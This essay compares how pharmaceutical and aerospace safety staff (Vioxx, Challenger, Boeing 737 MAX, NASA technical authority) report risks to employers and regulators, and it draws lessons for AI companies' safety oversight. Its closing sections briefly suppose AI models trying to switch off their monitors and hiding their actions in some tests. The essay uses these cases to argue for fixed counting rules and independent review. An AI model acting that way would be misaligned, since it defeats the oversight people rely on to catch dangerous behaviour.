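Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates it in the European Union. EMA's *Draft guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices* gives the purpose of pharmacovigilance as watching the safety of authorised medicines and detecting changes in the balance between their risks and benefits.

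Clinical trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26 per cent chance of producing even one case. If two million people then take the drug, it will cause liver failure in about 200 of them. Doctors will report only some of these, and liver failure has other causes, so somebody has to work out whether the reports are more frequent than chance would explain.

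### How an employee acquires legal duties

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every company that sells medicines in the EU to have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" available at all times. Suppose a company wants to sell a new arthritis drug and gives this job to Marta, a doctor on its staff.

1. The company proves that it has a qualified person when it applies to sell the drug, a requirement in the 2010 amendments that EU Monitor reproduces.
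2. Marta has to live and work in the EU and know enough about pharmacovigilance, in theory and in practice. If she were not a doctor, the company would also have to give her a medically trained assistant, under the rules on *Minimum requirements for the quality systems for the performance of pharmacovigilance activities*.
3. The company puts her position in writing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires a master file with her CV, her contact details and the name of whoever covers for her. The file also has to show that she has enough authority over the monitoring system to keep it working properly.
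4. The company gives her name and contact details to the national regulator and EMA. Regulators, for their part, are supposed to set up contact points for companies and for people who report risks, according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2012).
5. Reports start to arrive, and each has a deadline. The company has 15 days to send a report of a serious suspected reaction to an EU database, and 90 days for a minor one.
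6. Regulators inspect the system and can ask for the master file, which the company must hand over within seven days.

If a doctor in Lisbon reports that a patient on a company's drug has died of liver failure, the company's drug-safety officer doesn't have to decide whether telling the regulator would be disloyal. The law requires her to report the death, and the sales director can't lawfully ask her to wait until after the quarterly results. This removes much of the role conflict she would otherwise face.

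The law governing Marta's job is changing. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a new directive appeared on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions won't apply until December 2028. Until then the 2001 directive applies, along with more detailed rules that the Commission tightened in 2025. UGGC Avocats' *What does Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466 mean for pharmaceutical companies* lists organisational structure, outsourcing and data management among the areas where those rules are now stricter.

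The final compromise text of the new directive (Council of the EU, 2026) requires companies to tell regulators without undue delay about anything that might change the assessment of a medicine. This includes both positive and negative trial results, even from trials of unapproved uses. An AI company with a similar duty would have to report a worrying result from an experiment that it never meant to publish.

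### Authority without a veto

Marta's authority covers the monitoring system. She can insist that the company assess a report and send it on time, but she can't take the drug off the market. If she thinks the label needs a stronger warning and the head of research disagrees, she has to persuade him or hope the regulator sees the same pattern.

EU law gives more power to a different employee, the qualified person for manufacturing, who certifies that each batch of a medicine meets the legal requirements before the company sells it. Under the new directive, this person has the duty regardless of their relationship with the employer, and the employer must provide the necessary resources and access. If the company replaces them unexpectedly, it must inform the regulator immediately. Governments can suspend a qualified person who neglects these duties, and the suspension applies at every manufacturer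 they work for, so someone who gives in to a manager's pressure to sign risks their career.

Neither the 2001 directive nor the 2012 regulation prohibits a company from dismissing its pharmacovigilance officer for doing the job. EU data-protection law does give that protection to data protection officers, who monitor how organisations handle personal information. General whistleblower law may help Marta after a dismissal, but it protects her less than a ban written into the role would.

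Hardly anyone seems to have studied how independent these officers are in practice. The master file shows what authority a company says it has granted, but not what happens when an officer and a vice president disagree. Inspections give some evidence about whether the system works. The drug company Roche had the required officer and system, but in 2012 EMA announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports from a Roche patient-support programme in the United States that the company had not properly assessed for side effects. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, though many of these patients were seriously ill and may have died of their disease. EMA later concluded that the lapse didn't change the balance of risks and benefits of Roche's medicines.

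### What Merck knew about Vioxx

The American company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits without admitting fault. The lawsuits made many internal documents public. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used them to compare what Merck's scientists had calculated with what the company published and what it told the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

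Merck hoped rofecoxib might slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. A treatment trial gave the drug or a placebo to 692 people who probably or possibly already had the disease. A prevention trial enrolled 1,457 people with mild memory problems to see whether the drug would stop them developing it. Neither trial showed a benefit, and in the prevention trial more people developed Alzheimer's on rofecoxib than on placebo.

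On 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician summarised the deaths in both trials in an internal memo, using the "intention to treat" method. This method counts everybody in the group they started in, even if they stop taking the pills. Researchers generally prefer it because people often stop when they feel unwell. If 20 patients stop taking a drug because of chest pain and four of them die a month later, a count of deaths "on treatment" could leave out all four.

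In the statistician's analysis, people on rofecoxib died at 2.99 times the rate of people on placebo. The confidence interval ran from 1.55 to 5.77, so even the low end meant a 55 per cent increase. In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different counts.

| Deaths | Internal analysis, April 2001 | Report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment trial, rofecoxib | 13 of 346 | 14 of 346 |
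| Treatment trial, placebo | 3 of 346 | 8 of 346 |
| Prevention trial, rofecoxib | 21 of 723 | 15 of 721 |
| Prevention trial, placebo | 9 of 732 | 9 of 729 |
| Both trials, rofecoxib | 34 | 29 |
| Both trials, placebo | 12 | 17 |

The July report to the FDA counted deaths in the treatment trial for three months after it ended, which added five deaths on placebo and one on rofecoxib. But in the prevention trial it left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped the pills, which removed six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. A scientist could defend either rule by itself, but together they cut the difference between the groups from 22 deaths to 12, and the report stated that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

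The FDA, still uneasy, asked in December 2001 whether the prevention trial's safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about the excess deaths in the treatment trial. A safety monitoring board is a group of experts, usually from outside the company, who review a trial's results while it is running and can recommend stopping it. Merck answered that the prevention trial had no such board. It had not told the ethics committees about the deaths because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and it described the differences as small and most consistent with chance.

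Merck had some reasons for this view. The staff who ran the prevention trial did not know which patients were taking rofecoxib, and sharing the figures could have spoiled the trial. Psaty and Kronmal accept that counting only deaths on treatment can be better for detecting a harm that occurs while people are taking a drug. Some patients also died long after they had stopped treatment, which makes a direct effect of the drug less likely. But by the published count, 11 of the 12 people who died more than 48 weeks after stopping had been on rofecoxib. Slides for an internal meeting in November 2001 also showed more than twice the risk of death on rofecoxib, by either method of counting, when these trials were combined with a third, so by then it was hard to maintain that the deaths were due to chance.

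The prevention trial went on for about two more years, during which another 20 people in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group died. Psaty and Kronmal think a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Its published articles on the two trials gave numbers of deaths but no statistical tests, and called the drug generally well tolerated. Merck employed eight of the prevention-trial article's 11 authors. According to HealthDay's *Vioxx Court Documents Show Minimized Mortality Risk*, a companion study found that Merck employees had written manuscripts on rofecoxib that then appeared with academics as first authors.

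Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx* notes that Merck denied any wrongdoing. In 2006 John Martin, a former federal judge hired by a committee of Merck's own directors, had already cleared its executives of acting in bad faith over Vioxx. Kronmal also had a competing interest, since lawyers for people suing Merck had paid him as an expert witness. That could have affected which documents he thought important, but the figure of 2.99 came from Merck's statistician. When Kronmal reanalysed the complete data, he got a smaller ratio of 2.13, with 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo. Heart disease caused 21 of the deaths on rofecoxib and six of those on placebo.

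Ross, Madigan and colleagues (2009) later combined 30 trials, with about 20,000 participants in total, in *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data*. They calculated that by June 2001 the data already pointed to a 35 per cent higher risk of death or a blood-clot event such as a heart attack, although the result was of borderline statistical significance. The evidence became clearer over the next year. Some of these researchers had worked for plaintiffs.

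The statistician did what a company would want a safety researcher to do, and found the danger more than three years before the drug came off the market. Psaty and Kronmal don't record whether he or she objected to the July report. Without the duty to report to the FDA, the agency would have had no numbers to ask about. But Merck still decided how to count, and the people who decided may have sincerely believed that the drug was safe. The professional auditors and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments also favoured their own side without needing to lie.

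### Employees who went to court

Some drug company employees have gone beyond internal memos and sued their employers. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 people who had brought 17 successful cases under the False Claims Act, a US anti-fraud law. Twenty-two of those interviewed were employees of the company they sued.

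Of those 22 insiders, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. One went to the head of his department, then an executive vice president, then the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president. Twelve said the company dismissed their complaint and told them to follow orders, and four were told that the conduct was legal. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit. Most of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had friends or family who urged them to sue.

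Sixteen of the 22 insiders noticed the problem after changing jobs, ten at a new company and six after a promotion. People who have done something for years may stop seeing it as odd. An AI company that wants to know which of its practices would alarm outsiders could ask new safety researchers after their first few months, before they get used to those practices.

Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from their companies, ranging from worse sales territories to threats and dismissal. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and one lost two houses, his cars and his retirement savings. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers had health problems that they put down to stress, and only two of the insiders still worked in the drug industry afterwards. The cases took 4.9 years on average. An internal complaint could make all this worse because it could help the company guess who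 had sued, even if the court kept the whistleblower's name secret.

Everybody in the study received money, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most thought it too little for what they had gone through, though 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important. All denied that money had motivated them. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), which defends companies in such cases, found this difficult to accept and pointed to a small Florida company that had received $155.6 million in awards. This is a fair objection to the interviews, since few people would tell a researcher they did it for the money. Drug and Device Law's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), also written by defence lawyers, dismissed the whole study as a summary of conversations.

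The interviews include only whistleblowers who won their cases. Those whose cases failed presumably fared worse, and employees whose managers listened are missing, as they would be from any set of lawsuits. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what can happen to a person who persists, but not of how often it happens. Only four of the 17 case summaries mention false or hidden information about a drug's safety. The rest concern matters such as inflated prices, kickbacks and sales for unapproved uses. One insider with a safety concern had autopsy reports and an email from the chief medical officer confirming the side effect, and said the company responded with a demotion.

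### A university researcher bound by a contract

Having outsiders do the research does not always solve the problem. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, was not an employee of the company whose product she studied, but a contract kept her results out of print for years. Rennie tells her story in *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in *JAMA*.

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid medicine, paid for Dong to compare it with cheaper versions. Under the contract, she could not publish the data without the company's written consent. Her results, which she had by the end of 1990, showed that the cheaper versions were equivalent. Boots, which had since bought the maker of Synthroid, said that her study was badly flawed and could put patients at risk if doctors acted on it. The university investigated the complaints and found only minor problems.

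*JAMA* accepted the article, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication. Boots had threatened to sue, and the university's lawyers had told her and her colleagues that they would have to defend themselves. Meanwhile, Boots's own scientists published a reanalysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion. The article came out in April 1997, after a newspaper exposed the affair and the company, by then under new owners, stopped opposing publication. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year.

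Dong had academic freedom, a salary that didn't come from Boots and no shares in the company, so she had few of the ties that an AI safety researcher has to an employer. But her contract mattered more, because it required Boots's approval before she could publish. A third-party evaluator that lets an AI company approve its report before publication has the same problem, and is likely to have less money for lawyers than the University of California.

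### Sponsorship and favourable conclusions

Cases like Dong's are memorable but may be rare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gives a broader picture. This review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, covered 75 papers, each of which compared studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others.

Industry-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also agreed less often with their own results.

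Sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so the bias must come mostly from other sources. A company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, leave a disappointing study unpublished or describe a modest result favorably. Some of the difference may not be bias at all, since companies have reason to pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality.

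The review found only four relevant papers on harm, the outcome that matters most for a comparison with AI safety, and they showed no clear difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies could have been anywhere from 36 per cent less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results about side effects. The review therefore does not prove that companies hide dangers, but it does give readers a reason to be more careful with a company's conclusions than with its data.

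### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt some of these arrangements without waiting for a law. The Vioxx trials suggest that a company should write down how it will count bad results before it sees them. Suppose a safety team runs 1,000 tests to see whether a model will try to switch off its monitor, and a filter cuts 200 of them short. The model makes the attempt 30 times, including 18 times in the interrupted tests. The company could truthfully report a rate of 3 per cent (30 of 1,000) or, counting only completed tests, 1.5 per cent (12 of 800). Readers should not put much trust in that choice if the company makes it after seeing both figures.

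A company could also give evaluators an unconditional right to publish after a short delay for security fixes, and promise to tell an outside body if it suddenly replaces its head of safety. These promises would be weaker than the legal duties in the drug industry, because the company could withdraw them when they became inconvenient.

Reporting duties need a recipient who can evaluate the reports and act on them. Marta's reports go to an agency that has a database, specialists who can interpret them and the power to take a medicine off the market. California and the EU already require developers of the most capable AI models to report some serious incidents, but much of what worries safety researchers happens in tests, before anyone gets hurt. A regulator would need staff who could tell an alarming test result from a trivial one. Without them, a duty to report everything would bury the important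 results, and a duty to report only what the company considered serious would leave the company with the same discretion that Merck had.

Drug regulators also agree on what counts as serious harm: death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and a few other outcomes. They can compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. AI researchers have no equally settled scale for judging a model that hides its actions in three tests out of a thousand, though they can compare it with the previous model. Merck and its critics argued for years over deaths, which are about the easiest outcome to count, so companies and evaluators should expect worse arguments over deception. Pharmacovigilance also depends on learning from early injuries in time to prevent later ones. If a model's first failure could be a disaster, regulators would have to rely on near-misses and tests instead.

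An independent data board looks more promising, and AI companies could set one up fairly soon. Outside experts could see safety test results while a model was still in training and recommend a halt if the results passed a threshold the company had agreed to in advance. Drug companies usually choose and pay the members of their own monitoring boards, so the boards' independence rests partly on the members' reputations and on a regulator that will ask why a company ignored their advice. Members of an AI board would also have reputations to protect, but most places do not yet have a regulator to ask that question. Companies should at least say publicly whether they have a board, so that others don't have to assume, as the FDA did with the prevention trial.

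The qualified person's role would be the hardest to transfer to AI companies. Marta works in a recognised profession with its own training and written guidelines, and hundreds of companies need somebody like her, so she can refuse an improper request and find similar work. The manufacturing qualified person can also check each batch against a specification, which is even more useful. A government could require each frontier AI company to appoint a safety officer who must sign before a release, much as some engineers certify their employer's products for a regulator. But nobody has written a specification for a safe model, so an officer who refused to sign would have little to cite besides her own judgement.

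## Engineers who warn about or certify their employer's products

Aerospace engineers who refuse to approve a product can usually cite specifications and years of test records as well as their own judgement, and some have legal powers given to them by a regulator. Managers have sometimes overruled them anyway. The evidence about these disputes is unusually detailed because investigators took testimony from both sides after the worst accidents.

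### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made for NASA. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The joint opened slightly at ignition, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold made the rings stiffer, which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

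In a memo six months earlier, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly had asked for a team to work on the joint. He warned that without one, NASA could lose a flight and the launch pad.

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how Thiokol's advice changed that evening:

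1. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the coldest flight had left thick black soot between the two rings, so gas had got past the first. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.
2. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, though he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April.
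3. Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took 30. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued with photographs and sketches until they could see that they weren't getting through.
4. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol's managers recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody answered.
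5. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He said that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. He later said he had refused to sign the recommendation, and a vice president in Utah signed it instead.

The officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument. Mulloy thought it had been settled at his level. Boisjoly told the commission that he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

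Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had changed. NASA normally made Thiokol prove that a rocket was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, so an AI company that requires its safety team to prove a model dangerous will release the model after an ambiguous test. A company that requires its developers to show the model is safe will wait, but it also has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, because nobody can prove a model completely safe.

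The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their argument relied on flights with damaged rings, and one of those had launched at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. Investigators later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been less than 1 in 200. Boisjoly and others later objected that the engineers didn't have all those temperatures available that evening. An evaluator who reports a model's failures should also include the tests in which nothing went wrong, because they can make a pattern much clearer.

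Another contractor's warning failed because of its wording. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could damage it. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA knew the company thought launching was unsafe, but his representative told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. NASA's managers took this as a caution, and the commission found the advice ambiguous. Ice didn't cause the accident, but the misunderstanding suggests that a safety researcher who means "do not release this model" should use those words.

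McDonald and Boisjoly both gave the commission evidence that embarrassed their employer. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility, but put him in charge of redesigning the joint after the commission's chairman criticised the company and members of Congress threatened its contracts. He stayed until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly was isolated at work, and some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave that summer, never returned to the job, and lost a lawsuit against the company. He later lectured on engineering ethics and won an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. McDonald's recovery depended on outsiders who could hurt Thiokol's business, and engineers can't count on that kind of help.

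### Pressure or gradual acceptance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage that the original design didn't allow, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. They saw erosion on a ring, analysed it, concluded that there was enough margin, and flew again, so the next damaged ring looked normal.

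Much of the commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's explanation. The booster project had waived a launch restriction six flights in a row, and its staff didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached higher levels. Boisjoly himself had accepted flights at ordinary temperatures because tests suggested that the second ring would seal early in ignition. In its history of the joint, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes managers who first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

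Thiokol changed its recommendation in half an hour with hardly any new data, and no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Pressure from NASA explains this better than gradual acceptance does. Mason denied that Hardy's remark had affected him much, and NASA's managers said they challenged contractors' data all the time. Vaughan accepted that there was pressure, but thought schedules and budgets had become such a normal part of the work that people could give in to them without feeling they were doing anything wrong.

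The two explanations call for different remedies. Protecting dissenters helps if managers are silencing people who see a danger, but it does little if the likely dissenters have stopped seeing it. An AI company might find that a model hides its actions in 0.1 per cent of tests, then accept rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent in the next four models because each is only slightly worse than the last. The rate would rise sixteenfold without anyone being threatened. Comparing every model with the first one, or with a limit set before testing, would make the increase obvious.

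### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. The FAA authorises Boeing, and Boeing assigns some of its employees to a unit that decides on the FAA's behalf whether particular designs and tests meet the rules. The FAA is supposed to review the newest and riskiest items itself.

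A member of this unit acts for both the FAA, whose authority she uses, and Boeing, which pays and promotes her. The FAA used to appoint such people individually and deal with them regularly, but under a newer system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's engineers, who know its aircraft better than anybody else. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But about 45 FAA staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. The FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated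 79 of 91.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. According to the House Committee, several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had known for years that a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that he considered the result catastrophic. None of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016, one of them also questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing reviewed the concern, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about it.

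These employees could speak up inside Boeing, and some did, but unlike drug companies' safety staff, they had no clear duty to report bad news outside the company. A safety researcher who works with an outside evaluator could easily end up in the same position if the company's agreement with the evaluator covers only the results the evaluator knows to ask for.

A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. More than 520 of the delegated staff had answered it:

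| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Had met it in more than one situation (of those who perceived pressure) | 80% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |

When Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the first figure, he emphasised the last. Both can be true, since employees may know how to file a report without it being safe to do so. Respondents blamed the pressure partly on workload, schedules and the confusion of having two roles, so the 39 per cent is not a count of people who were threatened. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, only about a third answered, and people who had experienced pressure may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to. Boeing's chief engineer said that the company trained managers in how to treat these employees, and that FAA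 auditors had agreed with its response. Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the survey figures came from Boeing.

In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020). Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle cases that included such charges, as part of a larger settlement (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $6.61 million in FAA Penalties*, 2021). The $1.21 million is a very small sum for a company of Boeing's size.

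### What the 2020 law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with an employee's delegated work (FindLaw). The supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats and assigning duties that conflict with the delegated ones, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Another section covers FAA approval, from January 2022, of the people manufacturers select for these jobs (govinfo). The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which addresses the silence about MCAS more directly than a ban on threats does.

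An expert panel created by the Act interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed (put on temporary unpaid leave) first. Some engineers had formally been given new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. A company supervisor with power over an engineer's salary also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA.

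The panel heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the delegated staff and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An engineer who resists her employer on the regulator's behalf will presumably be less willing to do so again if the regulator then sides with the employer. Many staff also doubted that Boeing's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their manager. That works well with a good manager, but the panel couldn't confirm that anyone tracked those reports.

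The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A senator said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that interference was still occurring. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The law, which had been in force for more than two years by then, gave the FAA grounds to act but evidently didn't stop people from trying to interfere.

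The FAA has kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and let the company resume issuing some certificates for individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. If somebody compares the two groups' results, they might show whether Boeing's staff are more lenient.

### NASA's separate technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) argued that investigators who blame only a broken part and the person nearest to it will propose remedies that are too narrow. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control engineering requirements and any waivers. NASA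 headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

NASA first set up a separate network of engineers with this authority. In 2005 and 2006, under a new administrator, it moved the authority into the engineering departments of its existing centres. Engineering, safety and medical staff now each have their own chain of command alongside the one for managers who run projects. The arrangement answers three practical questions:

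- **Who pays?** The money for technical authorities comes from outside the project they oversee, so a project manager can't cut their budget in return for an awkward objection.
- **Who can stop work?** A project manager can't waive a requirement that belongs to the technical authority without its agreement. When a decision puts people at risk, the technical authority has to agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will face it have to consent. In other disputes, the manager can sometimes proceed at the project's own risk while an appeal continues. NASA's safety chief can suspend dangerous work.
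- **Who hears appeals?** A dispute goes up both chains together, one level at a time, and can reach the NASA administrator.

NASA's administrator makes the final decision but also answers to Congress and the White House for schedules and budgets, so he or she isn't independent. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and safety chief both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another source of loose foam. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their reasons and overruled them. Neither appealed further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

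The new process was clearly better than the one in 1986 at getting an objection to the top. The safe return is much weaker evidence about who was right, since risky flights usually succeed. The shuttle programme's overall record is also weak evidence of improvement. It lost two of its first 113 flights and none of the 22 after Columbia, but at the old rate there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and inspected the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement can't all be attributed to the technical authority.

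A more recent decision went the other way. In August 2024, after weeks of argument about faulty thrusters, NASA chose to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing had maintained that it was safe for them. The empty capsule landed without trouble. The landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, but a manager worried about costs could easily use it to argue that next time.

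### Codes of ethics and the BART engineers

Many engineering societies require members to put public safety first. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer whose employer overrules her must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority if the decision endangers life or property. She must also keep her employer's information confidential, except where the law or the code allows or requires disclosure. The code therefore gives safety priority over secrecy in serious cases, but she has to work out which authority is appropriate and how much to tell it.

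Three engineers at BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, tested the value of such a code. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worried that nobody was properly testing the equipment that would drive BART's trains automatically. Their managers didn't act on these concerns, so in late 1971 the engineers took them to a member of BART's board of directors, who passed them to the press. The board sided with management. The engineers denied being behind the leak when managers asked, and BART fired all three in March 1972.

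BART opened that September. Three weeks later, a faulty component made a train speed up when it should have slowed down, and the train ran off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. The engineers hadn't predicted this particular fault, but the accident supported their view that BART needed to test the system more thoroughly. *Divided Loyalties* (1980), a book on the case by Robert Anderson and colleagues, also describes the managers' side. The managers saw the problems the engineers had raised as ordinary difficulties in an unfinished system, and thought the three men had gone around the chain of command.

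The engineers sued for $875,000 and settled for $75,000 before legal fees. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, argued in a brief to the court that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on this argument. The society later gave the men an award. Their denial had hurt their case, so a researcher who plans to rely on a code of ethics should expect her employer to examine her own honesty.

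Licensing can give a code of ethics more force. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, an employer can't give the job to a more agreeable person who has no licence, and an engineer who signs against her judgement could lose her right to practise. But American states generally exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, so most engineers in manufacturing don't need a licence. Software engineers have even less use for one. The national body that writes the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years.

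### What AI safety staff have and lack

AI safety researchers can cite a code of ethics too. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, requires its members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. It says whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, and warns that careless reports can also do harm. But researchers don't have to join, and the worst the association can do to members is expel them. If a company ignores a researcher's warning, as some former OpenAI employees say happened to them, the code may help her explain herself in public, but it won't delay the product's release.

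| | Who pays and promotes | Who can withhold approval | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineer, 1986 | Thiokol | Thiokol's managers and NASA | The same managers |
| Boeing unit member | Boeing | The unit member and the FAA | The unit's managers and the FAA |
| NASA technical authority | NASA, outside the project's budget | The technical authority, for its own requirements | Higher levels, up to the administrator |
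| AI safety researcher | The company, partly in shares | Usually executives or the board | Whoever company policy names |

Safety researchers have some advantages over these engineers. After a dispute, they may find work with an outside evaluator, whereas Boisjoly lived near a plant that dominated local employment. They can also run more tests, while Thiokol's engineers couldn't launch a shuttle just to test its O-rings.

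AI safety researchers' main disadvantage is still that they have no agreed standard for a safe model, whereas a Boeing engineer can say that a part fails a numbered requirement. Without a standard, Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of a launch would sound reasonable in many AI companies, which is another reason to set limits well before a release.

An AI company could copy much of NASA's system without waiting for a law. It could fund release reviewers separately from the team that builds the model, let them withhold approval over a short list of dangers, and send disputes to the board with both sides' arguments in writing. OpenAI moved away from this kind of separation when it merged safety and research. Such a merger has some merit, because safety staff who work closely with developers learn about problems sooner and can fix them more easily. The company could keep most of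 its safety staff in the merged group and still give the final review to people outside that group's chain of command.

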